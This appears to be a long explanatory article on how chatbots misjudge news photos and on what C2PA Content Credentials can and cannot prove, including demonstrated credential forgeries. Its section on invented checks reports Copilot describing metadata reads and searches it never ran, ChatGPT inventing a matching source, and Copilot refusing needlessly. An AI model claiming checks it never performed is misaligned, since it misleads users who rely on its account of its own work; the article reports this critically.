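Grok appears in 23 of the 33 entries and ChatGPT in nine, with some entries covering several models. Full Fact doesn't report how many questions it asked, so the list can't be used to calculate an error rate. The mix of errors also depends on which pictures were checked. Full Fact mostly checks claims that turn out to be false, which gives a chatbot few chances to call a genuine picture fake. The Tow Center used only genuine photos, so its test could not show whether chatbots accept fakes.

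The companies objected to the method. Google said that Full Fact had used outdated Gemini models through a channel for developers, and that the Gemini website debunked the same claims when Google retried them. But Google ran its retest after Full Fact had contacted it, when Full Fact's articles on the claims were already online, an advantage people don't have when they ask about a new picture.

OpenAI said the questions contained links to social media posts instead of the image or video files. This is a stronger objection, because a model that can't open a link may answer from the surrounding text. It may also invent a description, as the models did in the tests by Asadi and colleagues. That might explain some of the stranger answers. Gemini 3.1 Pro identified an AI-generated image of a political rally in Wigan as "the back of a bus", and ChatGPT identified it as a car boot sale. But a user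 who pastes a link into a chatbot could get the same kind of answer.

Publishing a fact-check often corrected the chatbots' answers. Every model that had accepted the Ryanair picture later rejected it. But two Gemini models still called an AI-generated image of Earth from the Artemis II mission real, and Gemini 3.1 Pro still called the market fire AI-generated. Grok dropped a false quotation attributed to Zohran Mamdani, the mayor of New York, but then denied that he was the mayor.

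### Real pictures in the wrong country

Pictures of hunger, burials and bombed buildings look much alike from one war to the next, so they are especially easy to attribute to the wrong one. In August 2025, the AFP photographer Omar al-Qattaa photographed Mariam Dawwas, an emaciated nine-year-old, in her mother's arms in Gaza City. Orsini and Mahieddine report in *Grok, is that Gaza?* that Grok identified her as Amal Hussain, a seven-year-old in Yemen in 2018. People then accused Aymeric Caron, a French legislator who had posted the photo, of spreading disinformation.

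Grok eventually acknowledged the mistake, but the next day it again said the photo was from Yemen. Correcting a chatbot in one conversation does not retrain the model, so the next person to ask can get the same wrong answer. Le Chat, a chatbot from the French company Mistral, gave the same location, even though its training data include AFP articles. Its agreement with Grok was weak evidence that the answer was right, because the same older pictures may have misled both.

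The same month, *Grok gets it completely wrong with claims about Gaza girl photo* (Dirga, 2025) traced a similar rumour to Grok, which had misidentified another photo of a hungry girl in Gaza as one taken in Iraq in 2014.

Sometimes chatbots give conflicting answers, so the user can tell that at least one is wrong. *A photo of Iran's bombed schoolgirl graveyard went around the world* (McClure, 2026) describes a genuine photo of a cemetery in Minab, Iran, taken before the burial of schoolgirls killed in a military strike. Gemini linked it to the 2023 earthquake in Turkey, and Grok linked it to Covid burials in Jakarta in 2021.

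### Fakes that match the news

In September 2026, Kevin Dietsch of Getty Images photographed a White House state dinner for the Chinese leader Xi Jinping. The next day, people shared an altered copy in which Elon Musk, one of the guests, seemed to be balancing cutlery on his finger. For *If You Ask Grok, Elon Musk Acted Like a Jackass*, Novak (2026) showed the altered picture to four chatbots. ChatGPT identified it as fake. Gemini also rejected it, because the fork and spoon looked "warped and fused". Copilot said there wasn't enough evidence to decide.

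Grok called the picture real and, when Novak asked again, said it was sure. Its reason was that the people, clothing and room all matched the dinner. They matched because whoever altered the photo had started from a real photograph of that dinner. Those details were therefore about as likely to appear in the altered copy as in the original, a likelihood ratio close to 1. The doubtful part was Musk's hand, and comparing it with the Getty photo would have settled whether the picture was real.

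Grok used similar reasoning about an AI-generated image that people shared after a mass stabbing on a train near Huntingdon, England, in November 2025. The image showed an injured man lying in a carriage. According to Full Fact's *Grok and Google Lens AI overviews claim fake imagery shows Huntingdon train* (2025), Grok called it a genuine photo and said that the scene matched eyewitness accounts. Such a match shows very little, because anyone can read the accounts before making a fake. The image was wrong in details that the news reports didn't supply. The seats were unlike those on the real train, and the lettering on the uniforms was garbled.

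Google Lens now adds AI-written summaries to its reverse image search results. In repeated searches for the Huntingdon image, these summaries variously described it as the attack, a still from a BBC report, a promotional picture for a television drama and a police training exercise. One summary linked to a BBC article that did not contain the image.

A chatbot can also fail to recognise a picture made with its own company's software. NDTV's *When AI Tries To Identify AI* (2025) carries an AFP report about a fake photo that seemed to show Elizaldy Co, a former Philippine lawmaker facing corruption charges, in Portugal. Google's AI Mode, a chatbot built into its search engine, called the photo authentic. AFP traced the photo to its creator, who said he had used Google's image generator. A chatbot keeps no record of the images a related tool has made for other people, so it needs something like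 a watermark check to recognise them.

A chatbot's answer may also depend on when somebody asks. In June 2025, during the war between Israel and Iran, an AI-generated video of a bombed airport drew almost seven million views on X. DFRLab, a research group at the Atlantic Council, counted 353 requests for Grok's opinion of the video and 312 replies (*Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war*, 2025). Michigan Public's *As Iran and Israel fought, people turned to AI for facts* (2025) quotes Grok saying in one reply that the video "likely shows real damage" and in another that it was "likely not authentic". According to The Express Tribune's *Grok churns out fake facts about Israel-Iran war*, Grok sometimes reversed itself within a minute, and some replies identified the airport as one in Beirut, Gaza or Tehran.

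Asking the same question again in a new conversation can expose this kind of instability, and conflicting answers are a reason to trust neither. Answers that agree may still be wrong, as Grok's were about the dinner.

### Genuine pictures called fake

All ten of the Tow Center's photos were genuine, but every chatbot called at least one AI-generated. ChatGPT's o4-mini-high mislabelled six this way. GPT-5 rejected a Reuters photo of destruction in Gaza because what it called a thorough search had not found the picture at any reputable news outlet. Reuters had distributed the photo, so the search had missed it. Some chatbots also gave different answers for a downloaded photo and a screenshot of it, labelling one AI-generated and the other real.

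Full Fact's *Grok wrongly claims footage of Glasgow fire shows blaze in Tel Aviv* (2026) reports two mistakes Grok made in March 2026 about a fire near Glasgow Central Station. Grok accepted a false caption that placed a video of the fire in Israel, and it told another user that a real photo of the fire was AI-generated. Full Fact confirmed the photo by matching it to a street near the station and to other pictures of the scene.

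Such mistakes can discredit whoever shared the picture. In June 2025, California governor Gavin Newsom posted photos of National Guard troops sleeping on floors in Los Angeles. Michigan Public reports that some people accused him of sharing a fabrication after ChatGPT identified one of the photos as fake. The team of Hany Farid, a Berkeley professor of media forensics, later authenticated the photo. Other people claimed that the photos showed troops in Kabul in 2021, and PolitiFact traced that claim to wrong answers from ChatGPT and Grok. The San Francisco Chronicle had published the photos first, and finding its article would have corrected both mistakes.

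Farid also warns of the "liar's dividend", the advantage people gain when they are caught on camera but can plausibly dismiss the genuine recording as AI-made. If a chatbot calls the recording fake, they can cite its answer.

### Invented checks and needless refusals

Some chatbots support wrong answers by describing checks they never ran. In the Tow Center test, Copilot wrote a long forensic report on a photo of an earthquake in Myanmar. It claimed to have read the file's metadata, used three reverse image search engines, calculated the sun's position and searched US copyright records. The file was a screenshot with no such metadata. Copilot concluded that someone named John Smith had taken the photo at Saint Basil's Cathedral in Moscow.

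A single invented detail is harder to notice. ChatGPT said that the video of the Glasgow fire matched footage an Israeli news outlet had posted on 26 October 2024, and named a street in Tel Aviv. Dawn reports that Grok cited scientific expeditions in support of an AI-generated video of a giant anaconda. Such details make an answer sound researched, and they might be good evidence if the research had happened. Users can test such an answer by asking for the page that carries the picture and opening it, a test that the BBC link for the Huntingdon image would have failed.

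Copilot failed in a different way when asked about the state dinner. It made no false claim, but its refusal was needless because the Getty original was publicly available and easy to find, and it would have settled the question.

Declining to authenticate an image may do less harm than giving a wrong answer. When NPR reporters asked about an image said to show the war between Israel and Iran, Claude replied that it could not authenticate the image. ChatGPT and Gemini correctly replied that the image was not from that war, but then attributed it to the wrong military operations. Claude did not tell the reporters that the image was not from the war, but it also did not give them a false origin for it.

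Letting a chatbot work for longer doesn't necessarily make it more accurate. In the Tow Center test, chatbots with deep research switched on declined to answer less often or sounded more certain, but their extra answers weren't reliably correct.

### What chatbots do well

These cases show how chatbots fail but not how often, because reporters seldom write about a chatbot that gets a photo right. On the recent claims in VERITAS, the best models with web search were right about 90% of the time.

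Chatbots can also be good at working out where a photo was taken. In June 2025, the investigative group Bellingcat gave 20 models 25 of its staff's holiday photos from around the world and compared the models with Google Lens. The Map Room's *AI Chatbots and Geolocation* (2025) reports that a few ChatGPT models did slightly better than Lens and the rest did worse. The best model was o4-mini-high.

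Two months later, Bellingcat tested 24 models on the 20 photos it had not yet published, scoring each answer from 0 for no attempt to 10 for an accurate and specific location. GIJN's *Updated Test of 24 LLMs for Geolocation* reports that Google's AI Mode came first. GPT-5 did considerably worse than the older o4-mini-high. In one case, GPT-5 named the wrong country for a city street that o4-mini-high had correctly identified.

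In the Tow Center test, those two ChatGPT models ranked in the opposite order. GPT-5 did best at tracing the photos, while o4-mini-high called more genuine photos fake than any other model did. The order probably changed because the two sets of pictures call for different skills. A private holiday photo has no published copy to find, so the model has to rely on hills, road signs and buildings. For an agency photo, finding the published copy is faster and also gives the date and the photographer.

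Reading clues is therefore most useful for a picture with no history online, such as a new video from a resident of Kelderby. Most of the chatbots the Tow Center tested could read out-of-focus signs in a photo of a protest in Los Angeles, which helped them find the exact spot. Foeke Postma, who ran Bellingcat's tests, told CJR that models sometimes detect plants, building styles or languages that he would not immediately recognise. Eliot Higgins of Bellingcat, quoted in Willison (2025), compares the change to replacing a hand whisk with an electric one, because the work goes faster but somebody still has to check the result.

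One of Bellingcat's photos shows a hotel on the Dutch coast at Noordwijk, with a Ferris wheel behind the dunes. Many of the older models misidentified the location as Scheveningen, another Dutch seaside town with a Ferris wheel. A quick check of a single picture of Scheveningen would have exposed the mistake, because the wheel there stands on a pier.

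## What does a Content Credential prove?

Chatbots have to guess where most news pictures come from, because few files carry a reliable record of their origin. A Content Credential, a signed record of a file's origin and edits, is an attempt to provide one. The format comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group that includes Adobe, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon, and its newest version, 2.5, dates from October 2026. A credential can show that a particular company's camera or program signed a file and that the signed parts have not changed since, but not that the scene was real or that the caption is right.

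### How the record works

The record consists largely of assertions, which are statements about the file, such as that the picture was taken at a certain time, cropped, or generated by an AI system. The software that makes the record writes these assertions, so they are only as accurate as that software and its user.

Hashes make changes to the picture and the assertions detectable. A hash is a number that a program calculates from a file. SHA-256, a widely used method, turns a file of any size into 256 binary digits. This allows about 10⁷⁷ different values, so two different pictures will practically never share a hash by chance. Changing a single pixel produces a completely different hash. One of the assertions contains the picture's hash.

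A digital signature then shows who made the record. The signer has two linked keys, which are very large numbers, and keeps one private while publishing the other. Producing the signature takes the private key, but anyone can check it with the public key. The software gathers the hashes of all the assertions into a list called the claim, and signs the claim:

picture → hash in an assertion → hash of that assertion in the claim → signature

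Anyone who alters the picture would also have to replace its hash, which changes the assertion and therefore the claim. The old signature would then no longer match, and making a new one requires a private key.

A public key doesn't reveal whose it is, so the record also includes a certificate. The certificate is issued by a certificate authority, a company that checks applicants, and states that the key belongs to a certain product or organisation. The program that checks the record has a trust list of the authorities it accepts. Without this list, anyone could create a pair of keys and label them "Reuters". C2PA explains in its guide to Content Credentials that the core format doesn't identify the photographer, but that extensions can add a name.

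### One photo from phone to reader

Suppose a Kelderby resident photographs the flooded street with a Google Pixel 10 Pro. The phone's camera app hashes the photo, writes the assertions and signs the claim.

The resident then crops out a parked car, using an editing program that supports the format. The program first checks the phone's record against the uncropped photo, and stores that record and the result of the check as an "ingredient" of the new file. It then hashes the cropped photo, adds an assertion about the crop and signs a new claim with its own key. The phone's signature can't cover the cropped photo, because cropping changed the hash.

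A reader later opens the cropped photo in a checking program. The program finds the newest record and verifies its signature, then any timestamp. It may also check whether the authority has revoked the certificate, which authorities do when somebody steals or misuses a key. It then checks the assertions and the ingredients. Finally, it hashes the photo and compares the result with the hash in the record.

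The uncropped photo usually isn't in the file, so the program reading the credential can't check it against the phone's record again. The reader has to rely on the editing program's report that the two matched. Someone could therefore use a rigged editing program to attach a genuine phone record to a different picture.

If the resident crops the photo with software that doesn't support the format, the old record may stay in place even though it no longer matches the photo. If the resident then opens the cropped photo in a supporting program, C2PA treats the new signature as an implicit endorsement of the crop, although no assertion mentions it. Gaps like this are common in television news. 小寺 (2026) notes in *ウクライナで拡散するAI偽情報*, a column for the Japanese site ITmedia, that Adobe Premiere supports credentials but the specialist editing tools in newsrooms do not.

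The reader's check can end in four ways.

| Result | What the reader can conclude | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Valid, with a signer on the trust list | The named signer's key signed this record, and the signed parts of the file are unchanged | Whether the scene, the assertions and the caption are true |
| Altered | Something changed after the signing | Whether it was a forgery or a harmless resize |
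| Valid, with an unknown signer | The file matches its record | Who signed it, since anyone can make a key |
| No credential | Almost nothing | Where the file came from |

Finding no credential is the easiest result to misread. A genuine photo can lack one because screenshots don't carry the original's credential and many websites remove credentials from uploads. Suppose 10% of genuine flood photos reach readers with a valid credential and no misleading ones do. Finding no credential then has a likelihood ratio of 0.90 / 1.00, which lowers a 50% probability that a photo is genuine to 47%. C2PA answers "Maybe" when asked whether people should distrust media without credentials, and advises against assuming anything from the presence or absence of credentials alone.

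### A signed video with false gunfire

In March 2024, BBC Verify introduced credentials for some of its images and videos. The credentials contained more than a technical history. BBC News Labs' *Embedding transparency, enhancing trust* describes a plan to include BBC Verify's checks in the published media, so that readers could see why journalists trusted a clip.

One of the videos showed an incident at a cemetery in Haiti, with the sound of gunfire. On 28 March, the BBC added a correction to *Transparency tool launched by BBC Verify*, saying that a social media user had "misleadingly edited in" some of the gunfire from an older, unrelated video. The BBC muted that part of the sound and changed its commentary.

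The hash and the signature had worked correctly. The false gunfire was already in the clip when the BBC signed it, so the signature protected it along with everything else. The credential was strong evidence that the BBC had published this file and vouched for it, but the BBC's checkers had missed the edit. A copy saved before the correction would still match its own record.

The format's supporters accept this limit. *Media Integrity and Authentication* (Young, Vaughan and colleagues, 2026), a report from Microsoft, which co-founded the coalition, states that validated provenance "is not proof that the content is true" and that readers' trust should depend on how much they trust the signer. According to *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (2026), joint guidance from national cybersecurity agencies also warns that legitimate signers can sign misleading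 statements. A camera can also sign a faithful photo of a staged scene.

The signature proves even less about the caption. The caption is usually part of the post, not the file, so anyone can attach a new one without changing the credential.

A credential can expose some false captions. Suppose somebody reposts a signed photo of a 2025 flood in Kelderby with the caption "9 October 2026". If an independent timestamping service recorded the signature in 2025, the photo must have existed by then, so the caption is false. A model that had only the image and caption could not have established this if nothing in the picture showed its date. A timestamp can't prove that a photo is recent, however, because people can add credentials to existing files. A timestamp from October 2026 would show that somebody signed the photo that month, but the photo could be older.

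### Which signers the checker recognises

Early products relied on an interim trust list. The coalition set up a conformance programme in June 2025 to replace it. The programme tests whether products follow the specification and meet security requirements. Certificate authorities on the official C2PA trust list issue certificates to products that pass. The Content Authenticity Initiative, an Adobe-led group that promotes the format, reports that the interim list has been closed to new certificates since 1 January 2026.

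Each certificate also states an assurance level, which depends on how well the product protects its keys and the signing process. LF Decentralized Trust (2025) lists four planned levels, two of which were in place when the programme started. Young and colleagues want checking tools to make the difference between high and low security clear to readers. They argue that an ordinary offline camera can't provide high-confidence provenance unless it has a secure enclave, which is protected hardware that keeps keys away from the camera's other software.

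Google's Pixel camera app and the camera app on some phones from the Chinese maker Vivo have passed the programme, but as of mid-2026 no dedicated camera had. Leica and Sony started signing photos before the programme existed, and many cameras still depend on other lists. Leica's certificates are on the interim list, while Canon and Sony have their own lists. Software that checks only the official list may therefore report the signer of a genuine photo from a professional camera as unknown.

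Sony gives out free C2PA certificates that can sign any file, so a valid Sony certificate doesn't prove that a Sony camera took the picture. Proving that requires a second, proprietary signature, which only Sony's Ci Media Cloud service can check.

IPTC, a standards body for the news industry, maintains a list of verified publishers that includes Agence France-Presse and the Irish broadcaster RTÉ. This list is separate from the C2PA list, which covers cameras and software. A reader who wants to know whether a clip came from RTÉ needs the publisher's certificate, because the certificate of RTÉ's editing software would show only which program signed the file.

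### Apple's digital negative

Apple took a different approach in September 2026 with Reference Image, an optional mode for the main camera of the iPhone 18 Pro and Pro Max. Apple (2026) objects that existing systems sign a photo only after the phone's software has processed it. An attacker who controls that software, or who feeds false data into the connection from the sensor, could get a fake picture signed. Apple also argues that a failure anywhere in a chain of edits can go unnoticed, a weakness that the Kelderby crop illustrates.

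In Reference mode, the image sensor signs the pixels before any other part of the phone can change them. Each sensor creates its own private key in the factory and never releases it. A separate security chip signs a few details that come from outside the sensor, such as the zoom. Apple calls the result a digital negative, because nobody can view it properly until software has worked out the colours and corrected for the lens.

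The user can then have the negative "developed" on Apple's servers, which Apple says can process the data without letting anyone, including Apple, see it. The servers check the signatures, apply the minimum processing and sign the finished picture. Gregory (2026), in *Will Apple's 'Reference Image' Feature Help Defend Against AI Manipulation?*, explains that the user ends up with both a normal photo, which anyone can edit, and a reference image that still shows whatever the edits removed. Every reference image carries the same Apple signature, so an outsider can't tell whether two came from the same phone.

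The scheme also provides both an earliest and a latest time of capture. The phone regularly fetches a signed time token from Apple, about every 15 minutes on average. The sensor data include the newest token, which the phone could not have had before Apple issued it. After the capture, the phone requests another. If Apple issued the tokens at 14:02 and 14:16, then:

14:02 < time of capture < 14:16

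An ordinary timestamp gives only the latest time at which a photo could have been taken. An earliest time would rule out an old photo of Kelderby that somebody had signed again during the new flood. The interval between the two times would be wider for a phone with no connection.

Gregory, who has spent more than a decade promoting verified capture at the human rights group WITNESS, considers this the most reliable approach so far for showing what a sensor captured. But a sensor can capture a picture on a monitor as accurately as it captures a real street. Apple runs a private AI model that looks for abnormal sensor data, but its technical paper does not specify whether the model looks for photographed screens. InfoQ's *Apple Reference Image Signs Photos at the Sensor* (2026) reports that developers raised the same problem and pointed out that the photographer's anonymity depends on Apple's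 servers. The system doesn't use location for verification, so someone checking a reference image would have to identify Kelderby from the church and the shops.

### What the signature leaves out

Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*, challenge the more basic promise that a valid credential reveals tampering. The team, mostly from the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, analysed the specification mathematically and tested checking programs. The problems they found came from data that the signature doesn't cover and from checks that programs may skip. They found no fault in the underlying cryptography.

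The C2PA specification lets software leave parts of a file out of the hash, so those parts can be changed without detection, although C2PA says that any alteration to the file or its record would stop the two from matching. The exception is partly for privacy, so that people can remove a location after signing. The Pixel 10 Pro leaves its GPS data out of the hash. Golaszewski and colleagues changed the location in a signed photo, and an approved checking program accepted the file and displayed the false location. Somebody could do the same to make a flood elsewhere appear to be in Kelderby. The researchers propose protecting the location with additional signatures, so that people could remove it but not replace it unnoticed.

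An attacker can also replace a Content Credential's timestamp, because the timestamp covers the signature but nothing in the signed data refers to the timestamp. An honest timestamping service records the current time, so the replacement would normally make a picture look newer, which would help someone pass off an old photo as recent. If a signed assertion includes the original capture time, a reader who compared it with the new timestamp would still see the discrepancy.

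The gap also affects how programs deal with stolen keys. The specification makes checking for revoked certificates optional, because asking an authority about a certificate can reveal which pictures somebody is viewing. The Content Authenticity Initiative argues that programs don't need to ask, since a trusted timestamp shows whether the signature dates from before the revocation. That argument fails if attackers can swap the timestamp. Golaszewski and colleagues would make the check compulsory. To keep authorities from learning which certificate somebody is checking, they would have programs download complete lists of revoked certificates, which the specification forbids.

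In one example, a photographer got a Nikon Z6 III camera to sign an AI-generated image, and Nikon revoked the certificate. Months later, Adobe's checking program still reported the signature as valid, while another program, Verifieddit, reported it as invalid. Neither mentioned the revocation. Credentials can also fail on files that nobody has altered. An image from a pilot project by Arizona's Secretary of State passed verification in January 2025 and failed a year later, but US law requires officials to keep election records for 22 months.

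C2PA states that products seeking certification undergo "a conformance and security evaluation", but Golaszewski and colleagues found that approval rested largely on what companies reported about their own products. Nobody examined how the products worked or their source code. Both descriptions may be accurate if the evaluation consists mainly of reviewing the applicant's answers. Trust over IP's *The C2PA Conformance Program* (2025) confirms that the programme began with self-assertion and planned to add independent assessment later.

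The coalition doesn't seem to have published a direct reply. According to Golaszewski and colleagues, version 2.3 and the Pixel 10 Pro include some of their suggestions, but version 2.4, from April 2026, addressed none of their remaining concerns. They call the format promising but advise against relying on it yet for journalism, financial disclosures or legal evidence. Their results give ordinary readers reason to be more cautious about the displayed place and time than about the picture itself, which the hash does protect.

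### Do AI models read credentials?

Like other metadata, a credential normally doesn't reach the model. Even if it did, its hash would no longer match the image after resizing. The check therefore has to run on the original file, before the system prepares the image for the model.

Separate software can check a Content Credential. An AI agent with access to the original file and permission to run programs could use c2patool, which is free. A chat app could run a similar check on every upload and give the model a short summary of the result, signer, timestamp and recorded edits. The format has a field for identifying AI-made content, so the model wouldn't have to infer this from the pixels. The model could also compare the timestamp with the date in the caption, which many readers wouldn't think to do.

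The summary would have to keep the four results separate. If the app reduced them to "verified" and "not verified", the model could easily treat a photo from an unlisted Leica like an altered one. Young and colleagues recommend that public tools consider showing only high-confidence results, and that any weaker ones look clearly different. They also suggest showing where in the picture an edit was made. For the Kelderby photo, that would let the model report that the resident had cropped out a car but had not edited the water.

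A chatbot may also claim to have checked a credential when it has not, as Copilot did with the metadata of the Myanmar earthquake photo. A user can test the claim by asking for the signer's name and the time of signing, then comparing the answer with what a separate checking program shows for the original file. If the user pastes that program's result into the chat, the model can use it but cannot verify it.

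## Do provenance records survive uploading and forgery?

A checking program can read a Content Credential only if the file still contains it. The Kelderby photo could leave the resident's phone with a valid record and lose it before reaching readers, because social networks usually discard much of a file's attached data when they process uploads. A fake can also carry a record that passes every check.

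### What platforms do with the record

The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025) describes a test with a single clip that reporters made with OpenAI's Sora. They confirmed that the clip's credential included the words "Created using Generative AI", then posted it to eight platforms in October 2025 with the default settings. No platform kept the credential or let users see it. Only YouTube gave any sign that the video wasn't real, in a description that viewers had to click to open.

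Indicator, a publication about online deception, ran a larger audit the same month. Over three weeks, it published 516 posts with AI-generated images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. The platforms labelled 169 of them, or 33%. Pinterest labelled the largest share, at 55%. TikTok labelled only videos made with its own AI tool, while Google and Meta often failed to label content made with their own tools.

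Indicator repeated the audit in March 2026 with more than 200 files from Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. The results depended on the tool, the platform and the device that uploaded the file. According to IPTC, LinkedIn, Pinterest and YouTube labelled everything from OpenAI's models. But Meta did not seem to be adding credentials to files from its meta.ai service, which left other platforms no record to read. The Oversight Board (2026), which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, has also expressed concern about reports that Meta applies the format inconsistently to its own AI output.

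The most recent test, *Drowning in AI Slop* (Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues, 2026), covers more tools. The researchers asked ten popular generators for a realistic image and video of a person walking down a street, and got 17 files because some tools made only one of the two. They uploaded the files to four platforms on 21 September 2026 and checked for labels a day later. The table compares their results with Indicator's from March.

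| Platform | Labelled, March 2026 | Labelled, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Instagram | 14% | 82% (14 of 17) |
| LinkedIn | 67% | – |
| Pinterest | 67% | – |
| TikTok | about a third | 59% (10 of 17) |
| X | – | 41% (7 of 17) |
| YouTube | about half | 63% (5 of 8) |

In September, the platforms labelled 36 of 59 uploads, or 61%. Two of the files, both from a tool called Luma, had a visible watermark but no machine-readable signal. Without the seven Luma uploads, the platforms labelled 34 of 52, or 65%. Labelling may have improved since March, but the two audits used different files. TikTok and YouTube missed the OpenAI files in September, while Instagram and X labelled all of them, but 17 files are too few to rank the platforms reliably.

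A platform can read a record and show a label but still discard the record. Rijsbosch and colleagues downloaded their posts wherever the platforms allowed it and found that most of the original signals were gone. The exceptions were signals that Google's and OpenAI's checking tools could read, which include watermarks in the pixels. TikTok consistently added a record of its own label to the downloaded files, but other platforms mostly did not.

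This loss matters even more for genuine photos. Platforms mostly label AI content, so the signed record of a real phone photo may leave no visible trace after an upload. A reader who wants to check the Kelderby photo should therefore ask the resident for the original file.

Labels were also less common on posts by other people. Rijsbosch and colleagues examined 400 posts found with keywords such as "flood" and "war". They identified 43 as deepfakes, meaning generated or altered media that could pass for authentic. Only 14 of those (33%) had a platform label. The true rate could be lower, because the researchers counted only media with clear signs of generation or alteration and may have missed the most convincing fakes.

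Some apps now display credentials. Sood (2026) reports in *Google Messages just made it easier to spot AI-edited photos* that Android users of Google Messages can open a photo's information page to see how the photo was made or edited, if the file has a credential. Since May 2026, people have also been able to ask Gemini to check a file for one, according to Indicator. Neither feature can recover a record that an earlier upload removed.

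### What a missing credential is worth

Suppose 95% of camera photos and 70% of generated images reach readers without a credential. These rates are invented, but they reflect the fact that several large AI companies sign their output while few cameras do. The likelihood ratio of a missing credential is then:

P(no credential | camera photo) / P(no credential | generated) = 0.95 / 0.70 ≈ 1.36

A missing credential therefore multiplies the odds that the picture came from a camera by only 1.36, which raises a 50% probability to about 58%.

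At the same rates, 5% of camera photos and 30% of generated images arrive with a credential, so the presence of a credential alone favours "generated" by 6 to 1. A chatbot that treated it as a sign of authenticity would be seriously mistaken. The credential's contents matter far more, because they may name either a camera or an image generator.

Stripping weakens even this small amount of evidence. If a platform removes 90% of the remaining credentials, 99.5% of camera photos and 97% of generated images arrive without one. The ratio of these two rates falls to 1.03, so a missing credential is almost useless for telling them apart.

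The 70% also covers everyone who generates images, including people who have no reason to hide that their images are generated. Anyone who wants to pass a fake off as a photograph can remove the credential by taking a screenshot. If every deceptive image lacks a credential, the ratio becomes 0.95 / 1.00, and a missing credential is very slight evidence that an image is fake.

Credentials may be much rarer than in this example. Goedecke, a blogger, cites figures from the image-analysis site FotoForensics that work out to about 600 signed images out of 900,000 a year, or less than 0.1%. Nearly all the signed images were AI-generated. The images sent to that site aren't a random sample of the web, but the figure gives little reason to expect a credential on an ordinary photo.

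A missing credential is stronger evidence if the claimed source should have produced one. *How Pixel and Android are bringing a new level of trust* (Lynch and Hanna, 2025) reports that the camera app on Pixel 10 phones adds a credential to every photo. Suppose the resident says that a file came straight from that app, untouched by other software. If the file has no credential, something in that account is probably wrong, though the resident may have forgotten that a messaging app compressed the photo.

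### Cameras that signed fakes

In August 2025, Nikon released an update that let its Z6 III camera sign photos. The company aimed the service at media organisations and others who needed a high level of trust in their pictures. Within days, photographer Adam Horshack found a flaw that made the camera sign a picture it had not taken. PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025) reports that he later got it to sign an AI-generated image of a pug flying a plane.

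Nikon suspended the service and revoked the certificates it had issued. Photographers could still sign new pictures if they kept their cameras disconnected from Nikon's online service. Revocation also had a limited effect, because common checking programs did not look for revoked certificates by default. Horshack's image failed verification when he turned that check on.

Revocation also penalised honest photographers. Nikon told customers that the credentials on their existing pictures "cannot be used as proof of provenance". A photographer who had used the camera at a real flood would have lost that proof, because the certificate alone couldn't distinguish genuine pictures from forged ones.

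In August 2026, security researcher David Buchanan presented an AI-generated image with a valid credential identifying it as an unedited photo from Google's Pixel Camera app (Buchanan 2026, *C2PA Cameras Do Not Survive Contact With Reality*). He also posted a video that YouTube labeled "captured with a camera", although no camera had recorded it.

Buchanan did not extract the private key from the phone's security chip. The chip can't determine whether the data it signs came from the camera sensor, so it relies on the operating system to send only genuine photos. An attacker who controls the operating system can get the chip to sign other files. The certificate remains valid, and their signatures pass every mathematical check.

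Google (2025) had acknowledged this dependence a year earlier, writing that the security of any claim depended on "the integrity of the application and the OS", and that both needed current security updates. After Buchanan's report, Google recognised the vulnerability but classified it as "Won't fix (infeasible)", because a real fix would require an impractical redesign of the operating system. The "captured with a camera" label disappeared from Buchanan's video soon after he published the demonstration, so he linked to another video.

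Google can fix individual software flaws with updates. Buchanan argues that updates mostly can't stop attacks on the hardware, and that governments and forensics companies can keep software flaws secret for their own use. He chose the Pixel app because it had the highest security rating in C2PA's conformance programme, so the demonstration also shows that a product can meet the programme's requirements and still sign fakes.

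A camera credential can remain useful even though forgery is possible, if people rarely forge one. Suppose 5% of genuine flood photos arrive with a valid camera credential. If one fake in 10,000 has a forged one, a credential is 500 times as likely on a genuine photo as on a fake (a likelihood ratio of 0.05 / 0.0001). If one fake in 100 has one, the ratio is only 5. Most people sharing an old flood photo wouldn't bother to break into a phone to forge a credential, but a government fabricating evidence of an attack might. A credential therefore deserves less weight when a well-funded group has a strong reason to forge it.

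### When the credential and the watermark disagree

A provenance record can be false even if nobody has attacked a camera, because C2PA's rules allow a signer to leave out the fact that an AI system made a picture. A watermark in the pixels may still reveal that AI made it, but a program that checks only the credential will miss the watermark.

In *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking*, Nemecek and colleagues added an invisible watermark to 500 AI-generated images and made two signed copies of each. One copy's credential named the image generator, while the other's described the picture as the work of a photo editor and did not mention AI. Both credentials were valid. When the researchers gave examples to a public checking site, it described the first kind of copy as AI-generated and the second kind as edited by a person. The site warned that it didn't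 recognise the researchers' homemade certificate, but a certificate from an approved product would have avoided that warning.

The watermark contained 256 binary digits, or bits. To detect it, the researchers compared the bits that the decoder read with the ones they had embedded:

bit accuracy = matching bits / 256

An unmarked picture should match about half of the watermark's bits by chance. The researchers counted a watermark as present if the accuracy, meaning the share of bits that matched, exceeded 0.75. If each of the 256 bits behaves like a coin toss, the standard deviation is √(0.25 / 256), or about 0.03, which puts the threshold eight standard deviations above chance. In the test, unmarked images averaged 0.502 and marked ones 0.999. Compression, cropping and simulated screenshots never lowered a marked image's accuracy below 0.90.

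Nemecek and colleagues then combined the two checks. The table shows how a checker could interpret each result.

| Credential | AI watermark | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Missing or invalid | Not found | Neither check identifies the origin |
| Missing or invalid | Found | An AI tool processed the picture |
| Valid | Not found | Only the signer's record describes the origin |
| Valid, mentions AI | Found | The two signals agree |
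| Valid, does not mention AI | Found | The record has left out the use of AI |

The combined check classified all 3,500 test images correctly, including 2,000 with contradictory signals. But the test was easy because the researchers controlled both the signing and the detection and used a single, very durable watermark. They included no signed camera photos, so the result doesn't show how often the check would wrongly flag one. The check also can't catch a fake whose maker has removed the watermark.

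A contradiction doesn't prove that the whole scene is fake, either. If an editing program had signed Ro Khanna's football photo without recording the AI blurring, the photo would have belonged in the last row of the table.

### Finding a record after the file has lost it

A watermark can also help a checker recover a missing credential. The Content Authenticity Initiative proposes "durable" Content Credentials, which combine the signed record with a watermark and a fingerprint. The signer keeps a copy of the record in an online database, and the watermark can hold an identifier for that copy. If the record is stripped from a picture, a checking program can read the identifier from the watermark and retrieve the copy.

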